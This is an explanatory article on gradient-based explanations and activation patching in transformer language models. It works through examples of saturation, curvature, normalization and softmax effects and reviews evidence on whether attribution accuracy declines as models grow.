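# Do gradient explanations fail in larger language models, and can global sensitivity analysis help?

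## What do a gradient explanation and a sensitivity analysis measure?

A gradient explanation is a set of scores for the inputs or internal parts of a neural network. Each score comes from a derivative, the rate at which the network's output changes when one quantity changes very slightly. Sensitivity analysis is the broader practice of finding which inputs of a mathematical model influence its output most, and derivatives are only one of its tools. It developed in the 1970s and 1980s in fields such as engineering and environmental modeling. Scholbeck, Moosbauer and colleagues argue that explaining a machine learning model is itself a form of sensitivity analysis, and that the two fields developed largely separately (*Bridging the Gap Between Machine Learning and Sensitivity Analysis*, 2023).

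Researchers who study language models use gradient explanations mainly because they take little compute. One backward pass through the network gives a score for every part at once. But a derivative describes the effect of a very small change, and the changes researchers care about, such as a different name in a sentence, are usually larger.

### From a prompt to a single number

A language model takes a text and gives a score to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Most language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions. The model first converts each token into an embedding, a vector of numbers learned in training. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position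 to which every layer adds its output.

A layer has two parts, a set of attention heads and an MLP, or feedforward block. The attention heads move information between positions. Each head computes a weight for the current position and each earlier one, takes a weighted sum of the transformed vectors from those positions, and adds the result to the stream. The MLP then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function, multiplies by a second matrix, and adds the result to the stream. The numbers between the two multiplications are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

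Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, and a component's activation is the number or vector it produces on a given input. Because everything adds into the same stream, Ferrando and colleagues can write the logits as a sum with one term per head, one per MLP layer and one for the embedding. These terms are not enough to determine which components matter, because a head in layer 3 also changes what the heads in layer 7 compute, and its own term leaves out that indirect effect.

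An explanation also needs a single number to explain, but a model produces tens of thousands of logits at each step. A widely used example is indirect object identification (IOI). Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied this task in *Interpretability in the Wild*, using GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The number to explain is the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

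Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 across 100,000 such prompts, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's mean probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is about 80%, presumably because the right name can be more likely than the wrong one but less likely than some third token. The model's measured performance therefore depends on the score used. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, prefers the logit difference because circuits that favor names in general raise both logits equally, so their effects cancel out. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, add that probability can miss components that push against the right answer.

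The choice gets harder when a model writes several tokens, because each token becomes an input to the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that an attribution (any assignment of importance scores) has no fixed meaning until its user states the score, the output, the generation process, what stays fixed, and which features may receive credit. In a test on 120 questions, the model's own earlier words received 29% of the attribution and the question 25%. These shares are a fair measure of what helped to predict the next token but a poor measure of how much the question shaped the answer. Measuring the question's influence would require holding the earlier words fixed and giving credit only to the prompt.

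### Gradient scores for tokens

Let $f$ be the chosen score and $x_i$ the embedding of token $i$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_i} f$ is the vector of partial derivatives of $f$, one for each number in the embedding. There are two common ways to boil it down to one score per token. The gradient norm is the length of the vector,

$$\|\nabla_{x_i} f\|,$$

and input-times-gradient is its dot product with the embedding,

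$$x_i \cdot \nabla_{x_i} f.$$

The norm is never negative, so it shows how sensitive the output is to a token but not whether the token raises or lowers the score. Input-times-gradient has a sign. It also has a simple reading: it estimates, by a straight-line approximation, how far the score would fall if zeros took the place of the embedding. (A vector of zeros is not a word, which is a reason for some caution about that reading.)

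A made-up model with three tokens and one number per token shows the difference. Let the score be

$$f = x_1^2 + x_2 x_3,$$

and let the input be $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, $x_3 = 0$. The derivatives are $2x_1 = 2$, $x_3 = 0$ and $x_2 = 3$. With one number per token the gradient norm is just the absolute value, so the norms are 2, 0 and 3, and the third token comes out on top. Input-times-gradient gives 2, 0 and 0. The third token has dropped to nothing because its value happens to be zero, a limitation of gradient methods that Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, also list.

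### Patching a component

For components there is a more direct method, activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value from another prompt and measures the change in output. For the IOI prompt above, Nanda's second prompt is the same sentence with "Mary gave the bag to" at the end, so that the right answer becomes "John". Researchers call the original prompt clean and the altered one corrupted. The procedure takes three runs:

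1. Run the model on the clean prompt and store its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and record the logit difference.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one component's activation with the stored one, and let the later layers recompute.

Write $M(a)$ for the score as a function of the component's activation $a$, and $\delta$ for the stored activation minus $a$. In the notation of Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, the component's effect is

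$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a).$$

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt and −3 on the corrupted one, and patching one head raises it from −3 to −1, an effect of 2. Zhang and Nanda divide this effect by the gap between the two prompts, which is 6 here, so patching the head closes a third of the gap.

The result of patching depends on the pair of prompts because, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, patching traces only what differs between them. If both prompts call for a name, a component that detects this does the same thing in both runs, so patching it changes nothing, however much the model relies on it. The result also depends on the direction of patching. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run finds components that are sufficient to restore the behavior, while copying corrupted activations into the clean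 run finds components that are necessary for it. If an output needs both A and B, restoring A alone won't recover the output, but corrupting A alone will break it.

The bigger practical problem is cost, since every patch needs its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neurons to patch in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, with each neuron counted once per token position. Nanda's attribution patching avoids this by replacing the intervention with a gradient-based estimate:

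$$\hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass are enough to compute the formula for all components. Nanda estimates that this reduces the computation by a factor of about 30,000 for the heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt. The formula closely resembles input-times-gradient, but it compares each activation with one the model produces on another prompt instead of with zeros.

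Suppose the head's activation in this example has only two numbers, which patching changes from (1, 0) to (3, 1), and the gradient in the corrupted run is (0.5, 0.4). The estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.4, while the true effect is 2. The estimate is 0.6 too low because the gradient changes between the two activations. Nanda proposed the method for finding candidates for real patching, which is a more modest goal than measuring effects.

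### Three questions that are easy to confuse

People who ask whether a token or a component "matters" may want to know what a tiny change to it does on a given input, what a particular replacement does on that input, or how much it affects the output across a population of inputs. These questions have different answers in the made-up model. For the population, let $x_1$ be 1 or −1, $x_2$ be 3 or −3, and $x_3$ be −1, 0 or 1, where the variables are independent and each variable's values are equally likely.

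| Token | Derivative at (1, 3, 0) | Effect of one replacement | Role across the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 → −1 changes the score by 0 | none |
| 2 | 0 | 3 → −3 changes the score by 0 | all the variation, jointly with token 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 → 1 changes the score by 3 | all the variation, jointly with token 2 |

Token 1 has a sizable derivative but no influence in the population, because its square is always 1. Token 2 has a derivative of zero only because token 3 is zero here. These numbers are all correct, but it would be a mistake to read the zero for token 2 as meaning that token 2 does not matter.

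A derivative measures the effect of a tiny change in an input. In sensitivity analysis, a local measure is the partial derivative at a chosen point, and *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014) notes that its value depends on that point. *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) adds that when inputs interact, as tokens 2 and 3 do, the derivative for one input also depends on the values of the others. Measuring the effect of a particular replacement requires an intervention, and activation patching is the usual one for components. Attribution patching instead uses a derivative to estimate the effect of a replacement.

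Global sensitivity analysis addresses questions about a population of inputs. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre says in its guide *Global Sensitivity Analysis* that a global method should evaluate each input variable while all the others vary as well. A typical result is the share of the output's variance that one variable accounts for. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, point out that the analyst must first specify a probability distribution over the input variables. A local analysis doesn't require one. For a physical parameter, the distribution may be a plausible range of values, but it is much less obvious what range a word in a sentence has.

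Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as its average patching effect over a distribution of prompt pairs, so their measure describes a population of prompts. But each patch still alters only one component while the rest of the model starts from its ordinary state on that prompt, so the average doesn't capture effects that appear only when two components change together.

### How researchers check an attribution

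Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches the effects found by intervening on the model. For attribution patching the check is simple, if expensive: patch the components for real and compare. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use the mean absolute error over $N$ components,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i - \hat{\Delta}_i|,$$

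and also count how many of the ten largest true effects appear among the ten largest estimates. An estimate can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Kramár and colleagues compare ranks and worry most about false negatives, components with a large effect and a tiny estimate. That is sensible given how people use the method: someone who patches only the top of the list will catch a false alarm there, but will never get to a component near the bottom.

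The usual tests for tokens are deletion and insertion, in which the researcher removes or reveals the top-scored tokens in order and measures how the model's score changes. Zhao and colleagues caution that these edits tend to produce text unlike the model's training data, so some of the change may be due to the unusual text.

Patching can also mismeasure a component's importance. When Wang and colleagues disabled the heads that copy the right name to the output in IOI, backup heads partly replaced them, which makes the original heads look less important than they are. An estimate that matched patching exactly would have the same flaw. Accurate scores for single components also don't guarantee that a group of them reproduces the behavior. Wang and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean how well a circuit (a subset of components) does the task compared with the whole model.

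Another kind of test checks whether the method recovers a mechanism that is known in advance, like the formula in the three-token example. Zhang and Wang mention a line of work that checks circuits against known causal structure in this way. Such a test does not depend on patching, but a planted mechanism may well be simpler than any that training produces.

Agreement between methods is weaker evidence. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Much of this disagreement may arise because the methods measure different things.

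### What "scale" can mean

A claim that gradient explanations get worse with scale could be about the number of parameters, the number of layers, or the length of the prompt. Nanda estimates that a standard transformer with $N$ layers and vectors of width $M$ has on the order of $NM^2$ parameters and $4MN$ neurons. Doubling the width quadruples the parameters and doubles the neurons, while doubling the depth doubles both. A longer prompt adds no parameters, but it gives each component more positions where it can be patched and spreads the attention weights over more positions.

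Of these, depth seems most likely to make a straight-line approximation less accurate, because it puts more nonlinear steps between an early component and the output. But comparisons between models rarely isolate depth. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a width of 768, while GPT-2 XL has 48 layers and a width of 1,600. The larger model is four times as deep and about twice as wide, which gives it about 17 times the parameters by Nanda's formula. If attribution patching did worse on GPT-2 XL, we could not tell from that comparison alone whether depth or width was responsible.

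## Why can a gradient miss what matters?

A gradient gives the exact effect of a larger change only if the slope of the output stays constant over that change. In a neural network it seldom does, because attention, normalization and the MLPs are all nonlinear. Some of them also make the effect of one component depend on the others, so even an exact measurement of that component alone can mislead.

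### Saturation

The simplest example has a single input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) uses the function

$$F(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x),$$

where ReLU, a common nonlinear function in neural networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. At $x = 0$ the ReLU gives 1, so $F = 0$. At $x = 2$ it gives 0, so $F = 1$. Moving from 0 to 2 therefore raises the output by 1. But the whole rise happens between 0 and 1, and the function is flat after that, so the gradient at $x = 2$ is 0. Input-times-gradient is 2 × 0, which is also 0. The function has only one input, and both scores give it no importance.

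This is saturation: the output is nearly flat around the current input, although a larger change would matter. *Axiomatic Attribution* turns the example into a requirement called sensitivity. If an input and a reference input (the baseline) differ in one feature and lead to different predictions, that feature should get a nonzero score. Plain gradients fail this. The average slope between 0 and 2 does better, since it is ½, and ½ times the distance of 2 gives the true change of 1. (Walker, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Integrated Decision Gradients*, put this figure at 2, which looks like a slip.)

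Attention can saturate in the same way. For each pair of positions a head computes an attention score, the dot product of a "query" vector from the current position and a "key" vector from the earlier one. The softmax then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. With only two tokens, the first token's weight depends on the difference $d$ between the two scores:

$$w = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d}}, \qquad \frac{dw}{dd} = w(1 - w).$$

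At $d = 10$, the weight is 0.99995 and its derivative is about 0.000045. If patching a key lowers $d$ by 20, the second token leads by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 20 × 0.000045, or 0.0009, but it actually falls by 0.9999, almost to zero. The estimate is about 1,100 times too small. Starting from a tie, the gradient can instead overestimate the change. The derivative there is 0.25, so if $d$ rises by 10, the gradient predicts that the weight will rise by 2.5, although it can rise by only 0.5.

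Kramár and colleagues found signs of this in Pythia-12B, an open model with 12 billion parameters. They used two prompts, one to be completed with Barcelona's country and the other with Beijing's. Attribution patching wrongly ranked some components low, and many of these were keys and queries that changed an attention weight a lot when patched. Recomputing the softmax exactly, and using the gradient only for the steps after it, removed many of these misses.

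Whole networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied a 22-layer image classifier. They raised the brightness of thirty random images step by step from black to normal. The score of the predicted class flattened out for every image, and for most at about 20% of full brightness. The scores before the final softmax and the activations in the middle layers also flattened, so the softmax can't be the only cause. In a photograph of a camera, most of the pixels with large gradients were to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas raised the score for "reflex camera" from 0.994 to 0.997, so the network could classify the image without them. Dimming an image is a much smoother change than replacing a word, so the same curves may not appear in language models.

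In *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, Hao (2020) set the weights of small LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one symbol at a time, by hand so that the right explanation was known in advance. One of these networks reads a string of brackets and predicts the next closing bracket, which depends only on the last bracket still open. Its units are so saturated that the gradient methods gave every bracket a score of zero. Another network detects certain pairs of letters, and Hao varied a constant that controls how saturated its units are. Raising the constant from 4 to 8 changed the output only from 0.761 to 0.762, but it reduced all the input-times-gradient scores to zero. Two networks that behave almost identically can therefore get very different explanations. However, Hao chose the weights to be extreme, and trained networks may not be as saturated.

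### Curvature

Saturation is an extreme case of a more general problem, which is that the slope changes between the original activation and the patched one. A Taylor expansion gives the resulting error in attribution patching. Let $g(t) = M(a + t\delta)$ be the score when the activation has moved a fraction $t$ of the way to its patched value. Then $g(1) - g(0)$ is the true effect $\Delta$. The slope at the start, $g'(0) = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta$, is the estimate $\hat{\Delta}$. The second derivative is $g''(0) = \delta^\top H \delta$, where the Hessian $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $M$. Expanding $g(1)$ around $t = 0$ and subtracting the estimate leaves

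$$\Delta - \hat{\Delta} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta + \Phi(\delta).$$

The first term is the curvature along the direction of the patch, and $\Phi$ is everything of higher order. Zhang and Wang show that $|\Phi(\delta)| \le L_3 \|\delta\|^3 / 6$, where $L_3$ bounds how fast the Hessian changes along the path. If the patch doubles in size, the estimate doubles, the curvature term grows fourfold and the bound on $\Phi$ grows eightfold, so estimates for small patches are more trustworthy.

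In the two-number example from the previous section, $\delta$ was (2, 1), the estimate was 1.4 and the true effect was 2. Suppose the second derivatives are 0.2 for the first number, 0 for the second and 0.1 for the two together. Then the curvature term is ½ × (4 × 0.2 + 2 × 2 × 0.1) = 0.6, which is the difference between the true effect and the estimate.

Curvature can also make a gradient overestimate an input's effect. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from attention, where the model multiplies a query by a key and both depend on the same input. If the input is 3, the query weight 4 and the key weight 5, the product is 12 × 15 = 180, so replacing the input with zero lowers it by 180. The gradient predicts a fall of 360, because it counts the input once through the query and once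 through the key. Adding the curvature term, which is 180 in the opposite direction, removes the error.

The curvature term helps much less when a function has saturated. In the two-token example, adding it raises the predicted fall from 0.0009 to 0.01, but the true fall is still about a hundred times larger. In the ReLU example, the second derivative at $x = 2$ is also zero, so the curvature term adds nothing.

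Zhang and Wang compare the curvature of a neuron's own activation function (the local curvature) with the curvature of the whole network after the patch. In three models, the network's curvature was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the local curvature alone gave errors above 750%, worse than no correction. They conclude that most of the error comes from the layers downstream.

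There is some reason to doubt this for neurons. If $z$ is the neuron's input and $a = f(z)$ its output, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = f''(z)\,M'(a) + f'(z)^2\,M''(a).$$

In the first term, the neuron's own curvature is multiplied by $M'(a)$, which measures how strongly the output depends on that neuron. Zhang and Wang's local formula uses $f''(z)$ without this factor. Because the factor varies in size and sign between neurons, the correlation could be weak even if every later layer were linear. Their results also suggest that the activation function is a source of error. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35% for patches to a neuron's input and 4% for patches to its output, and only the activation function lies between the two. The conclusion holds better for attention heads. They patch a head's output, which has no nonlinear function of its own, so any error there has to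 come from later layers.

### Flagging bad estimates

Zhang and Wang use the curvature term to warn of estimates that are likely to be wrong. Their reliability score is the size of that term divided by the size of the estimate:

$$\tilde{R} = \frac{|\delta^\top H \delta|}{2\,|\hat{\Delta}|}.$$

A score near 0 means that curvature barely changes the estimate, and a score near 1 means that curvature could cancel or double it. In the two-number example, the score is 0.6 / 1.4, or 0.43. Computing the score takes one extra backward pass and no real patching.

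They tested the score on 3,600 estimates for heads and neurons in Pythia-410M, and counted an estimate as bad if it was off by more than 50%. A randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Flagging estimates with scores above 0.3 caught 89% of the bad ones, but it flagged 40% of all estimates, and only 36% of those were bad. These figures imply that about 16% of all estimates were bad, so checking a flagged estimate is a little over twice as likely to find a bad one as checking at random. In another test on the same model, the same threshold flagged only 7% of components, so the amount of extra work is hard to predict.

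The score works much better for components with larger effects. When Zhang and Wang left out the quarter of components with the smallest true effects, the 70% figure rose above 97% in every model they tested. This makes sense because a tiny effect can have a large relative error without changing the conclusions.

For example, on the IOI task (choosing the right name to finish a sentence), head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small has a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of the model's 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so checking only the top 20 would miss it. The head's reliability score is 1.32, far above the threshold. Adding the curvature term raises the estimate to 0.404, still only about half the true effect, because more than half of the error is in the remainder. The reliability score can therefore detect a bad estimate that the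 curvature term can't fix.

### Cancellation

A component's total effect is the sum of its direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later layers. If the two nearly cancel, a modest error in either one can make the estimate of the total badly wrong.

Suppose patching a neuron has a direct effect of 1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.90, for a total of 0.10. The direct effect is easy to estimate with a gradient because little lies between the neuron and the output. The indirect effect is harder because it passes through more nonlinear steps. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10%, at −0.99, the estimated total is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. Overstating it by about 11% would bring the estimated total to zero.

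Kramár and colleagues looked for this cancellation in Pythia-12B by dividing each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. The ratio is 10 in the made-up example, while the median among Pythia-12B neurons with any direct effect was 0.77. For the three worst misses they corrected by breaking up the cancellation, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the explanation well, but the third neuron has no direct effect, so any cancellation there must be between different indirect routes. Three neurons on one pair of prompts are weak evidence, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on them. Kramár and colleagues also found that this kind of miss depends on the pair of prompts, so averaging over many pairs reduces the problem.

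A simpler problem is that gradients can cancel when they are added up to score a token. In one of Hao's networks, the gradients for the two numbers that encode each letter were always equal and opposite, so every letter scored zero. The gradient norm avoids this particular problem because it squares each gradient before adding.

### Normalization

Transformers rescale the residual stream vector before most computations. The original method, layer normalization, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Each component's contribution therefore depends on the size of the others. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) identifies this as one cause of self-repair, in which the rest of the model compensates for a disabled head. Removing a component shrinks the vector, so the normalization divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions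 get larger.

A simplified normalization that only divides a vector by its length shows the effect on gradients. Suppose component A adds (3, 0) to the stream and component B adds (0, 4). The sum is (3, 4), which has length 5, so normalization turns it into (0.6, 0.8). Let the output be the sum of the two entries, 1.4. Without A, the stream is (0, 4), which normalizes to (0, 1), and the output is 1. Removing A therefore lowers the output by 0.4, although A contributed 0.6, because B's contribution rises from 0.8 to 1. The gradient with respect to A's entry is only 0.032, so it predicts a fall of 3 × 0.032, or about 0.1, which is about a quarter of the real effect and a sixth of A's contribution.

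The problem is worse for larger pieces of the model. Multiplying the whole stream by a constant leaves the normalized vector unchanged, so input-times-gradient for the whole stream is exactly zero in this example, however much the output depends on it. Real patches replace the stream with one from another prompt. The new vector usually has a similar length but may point in a quite different direction. Nanda warned that attribution patching may approximate such changes badly, and Kramár and colleagues recommend ordinary patching for whole layers. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream, and Zhang and Wang treat normalization as close to linear for small changes.

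### Softmax redistribution

A gradient can also miss what matters when attention is far from saturated. For example, three tokens might have attention weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and values (the information the head copies from them) of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is then 1. If only the first token's score drops, the softmax moves its weight to the second token, which has the same value, so the output stays at 1. The same happens in reverse if only the second token's score drops. If both scores drop, the weight moves to the third token and the output falls to 0.

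Edin and colleagues, who describe this example, prove that the gradient vanishes in such cases. Let $s_j$ be the attention weight of token $j$, $a_j$ its score before the softmax, and $g_j$ the derivative of the model's output $z$ with respect to the weight. Raising one score increases that token's weight and takes weight from all the others, which gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s_j \sum_{k \ne j} s_k\,(g_j - g_k).$$

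Tokens with the same value have the same $g$, so their difference is zero. Tokens with a different value contribute almost nothing because they have almost no weight. For the first token in the example, the result is 0.5 × (0.5 × 0 + 0 × 1) = 0.

The gradient is accurate here as an estimate of patching. Changing one score alone has no effect, and activation patching would also show no effect. Edin and colleagues compare this to a firing squad of two, where either shot alone would kill. Stopping one soldier doesn't save the prisoner, but it would be odd to conclude that neither soldier was responsible. Whether to measure the separate effect or the joint effect depends on the question. If a change earlier in the model would lower both scores together, the joint effect is the one to measure.

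They also looked for such cases in real models, among the top 1% of attention weights by estimated importance. Every input contained some, on average between 65 and 1,200 depending on the model and dataset. In Llama 3.2 1B, disabling the two largest scores together consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of disabling each separately. The counts depend on cutoffs they chose for convenience, so they show that the pattern is common but not what share of attention it affects.

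### Shattered gradients

A gradient can also be so unstable that its value at one input is a poor guide to any other. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues built untrained ReLU networks that take a single number as input and have 200 neurons per layer. They computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Neighboring inputs had similar gradients in a network with one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise.

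A ReLU network's gradient is a sum over paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every neuron on it is active. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the neurons in a layer and that a quarter are active for both of two inputs. A neuron that is active for one input then has a 50% chance of being active for the other. The share of common paths halves with each layer, so the correlation between the gradients at two inputs is $1/2^L$ after $L$ layers, or about 0.001 for 10 layers.

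Residual connections, which work like a transformer's residual stream, give every path a way around each layer. The correlation then falls as $(3/4)^L$, which is slower but still exponential: it reaches 0.001 after 24 layers. The large improvement comes from combining residual connections with batch normalization, which rescales each neuron's values across a batch of inputs. If $\beta$ is a constant that scales what each layer adds, the correlation falls roughly as

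$$\frac{1}{\beta\sqrt{L}}.$$

For a 100-layer network, the theory gives about 0.1 with $\beta = 1$ and 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$. Transformers have residual connections but normally use layer normalization, which normalizes each position separately, so these exact rates may not apply to them.

### What theory predicts about larger models

| Mechanism | Greater width | Greater depth | More training |
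|---|---|---|---|
| Saturation | no prediction | no prediction | may worsen |
| Curvature | no prediction | may worsen | no prediction |
| Cancellation | no prediction | more routes that could cancel | no prediction |
| Normalization | may lessen for single heads | may lessen for single heads | no prediction |
| Softmax redistribution | no prediction | no prediction for its frequency | no prediction |
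| Shattered gradients | no change | worsens, slowly with residual connections and normalization | should lessen |

Only the result for shattered gradients is a theorem about size, and it applies to untrained networks. Its formulas include the number of layers but not the number of neurons. With residual connections and batch normalization, making a network four times as deep halves the correlation between gradients, which would be a noticeable loss but far from a total one.

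Zhang and Wang cite earlier work in which upper bounds on a network's curvature can multiply from layer to layer, but they decline to state a bound for the whole network. Under a bound that grows with depth, the error can grow too, but it doesn't have to. Their measurements are also mixed. In GPT-2 small, the rate at which the Hessian changes along a patch was highest in the first layer and fell steadily towards the last, as expected if every later layer adds some curvature. Gemma-2-2B, which has more than twice as many layers, showed no such trend.

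The entries for normalization are inferred from the worked example. A model with more heads and layers adds more terms to the residual stream, so removing one head should change the vector's length less. Softmax redistribution probably depends more on the prompt than on the model, since a longer text has more tokens that carry the same information. Greater depth makes it harder to decide whether the separate or the joint effect is relevant. Edin and colleagues note that the number of routes by which an early change can reach later attention scores grows exponentially with depth.

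Training may reduce shattering but flatten the gradients of important features. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest that this flattening happens only after the network has learned those features well and the input is far from the point where the prediction would change. If so, a better-trained model would give less informative gradients on the inputs it handles most confidently. Their experiments used a finished network, so they could not test this hypothesis. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training, but they analyzed networks only before training.

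## Do gradient explanations get worse as language models grow?

Theory gives only weak reasons to expect worse gradient explanations in larger models, so the question must be answered mainly by measurement. The measurements lean towards explanations getting modestly worse with size, with one case of severe deterioration. But the task, the size of the patched piece and the design of the model often matter more than the number of parameters. The largest model in the studies below has 27 billion parameters.

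### Finding the decisive example in a prompt

The most direct evidence that size is a problem comes from a test on tokens in *Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process Elicited in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024). The paper studies in-context learning, in which a model works out a task from examples in its prompt. In each prompt, every example but one fits two different rules. In one task, "aa" becomes "aaaa" and "hh" becomes "hhhh", which could mean either doubling the letters or adding two. Another example, in which "vvv" becomes "vvvvv", rules out doubling. The model then has to say what "i" becomes, and the correct answer is "iii".

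An explanation of that answer should give the most importance to the "vvv" example. Ye and colleagues added up the token scores in each example and counted how often the decisive example had the highest total. With ten examples in the prompt, guessing would succeed 10% of the time. They used five tasks of this kind and a simpler one in which the model only has to look up a value from earlier in the prompt, with a few hundred questions per task. The models included Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters and Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion. They fine-tuned the models to make sure they could do the tasks, and scored explanations only on questions the model answered correctly.

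In the Gemma-2 models, gradient methods tended to find the decisive example less often as the models got larger. Asking the model which example was most helpful worked better in larger models. The gradient result may not hold generally, because it comes from three sizes of one model family and the same methods also gave unstable results from task to task.

Scoring explanations by whether they rank the decisive example first is also unreliable, because the model may not need that example. Ye and colleagues removed it from the prompts and tested Gemma-2-2B again. In one task, the rule was either to pick the letter in a certain position or to pick the odd one out. Without the decisive example, the model still answered 98% of questions correctly when one of these rules was correct, but only 0.5% when the other was, so it evidently had a default rule. The default was correct in about half of the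 questions. On those, the model hardly needed the decisive example, and an accurate explanation of its answer could have ranked another example first.

Ye and colleagues use this to explain why erasing each example in turn, the best method in most cases, still fell short of 100% on some tasks. They report the default rules only for Gemma-2-2B. If larger models have stronger defaults, gradient methods would become less accurate with size even if the gradients were just as good. Erasure would become less accurate too, so a widening gap between the two methods would be better evidence of worsening gradients than a drop in gradient accuracy alone.

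A more confident final answer is probably not the cause. Suppose that only two answers are in play, that the correct one has probability $p$, and that $d$ is the difference between their logits. The gradient of the probability is then

$$\nabla p = p(1-p)\,\nabla d.$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is tiny when the model is confident, as with a saturated attention weight. But it multiplies every token's score by the same number, so it can't change which example comes first. If saturation explains the result, it must occur further inside the model.

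Lengthening the prompt hurt gradient explanations less than enlarging the model did. Ye and colleagues tested prompts with 50 and 100 examples, where guessing succeeds only 2% and 1% of the time, and they report that gradient methods stayed about as accurate or improved. Their detailed figures support this better for the gradient norm than for input-times-gradient. Across four models and six tasks, the correlation between accuracy and the number of examples was positive in 16 of 24 cases for the norm and 10 of 24 for input-times-gradient, but negative in all 24 for asking the model. Each correlation rests on very few prompt lengths, and some accuracy changes were as small as one percentage point, so the signs probably overstate how consistent the effect is.

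### Agreement with activation patching

For components, researchers can compare the gradient estimate with a real patch, so they don't need a planted answer. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) makes this comparison for eight models on the IOI task, using 100 pairs of prompts with the two names swapped. It covers patches to the residual stream, the attention outputs and the MLP outputs. The table gives the correlation between attribution patching and activation patching, where 1 is perfect agreement up to a change of scale.

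| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.671 | 0.961 | 0.551 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.728 | 0.981 | 0.507 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.695 | 0.879 | 0.501 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.684 | 0.933 | 0.717 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |

The decline is most severe in the Qwen2 models, where going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters lowered all three correlations, two of them by more than half. The other families show a weaker trend in the same direction. The table has four steps from one model to the next larger one in its family, each with three correlations to compare, and ten of these twelve comparisons show a drop. Some drops are trivial, such as from 0.507 to 0.501 for Pythia's MLP outputs, and the MLP correlations for GPT-2 rise before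 falling sharply.

Model size is a poor predictor of MLP correlation across families. Gemma2-2B is the second-largest model in the table and has the highest correlation, while GPT-2 small is the second-smallest and has the second-lowest.

A single bad estimate can also make a correlation misleadingly low. Suppose five components have true effects of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the gradient estimates are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 0. Four of the five estimates are perfect, but the correlation is zero. If every estimate were instead 50% too low, the correlation would be 1. One very bad estimate may similarly explain GPT-2 small's MLP figure. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues point to the model's first MLP layer, which works as an extension of the embedding and for which straight-line estimates are unreliable. The figure of 0.006 for GPT-2 large might also come from a few large errors rather than widespread failure.

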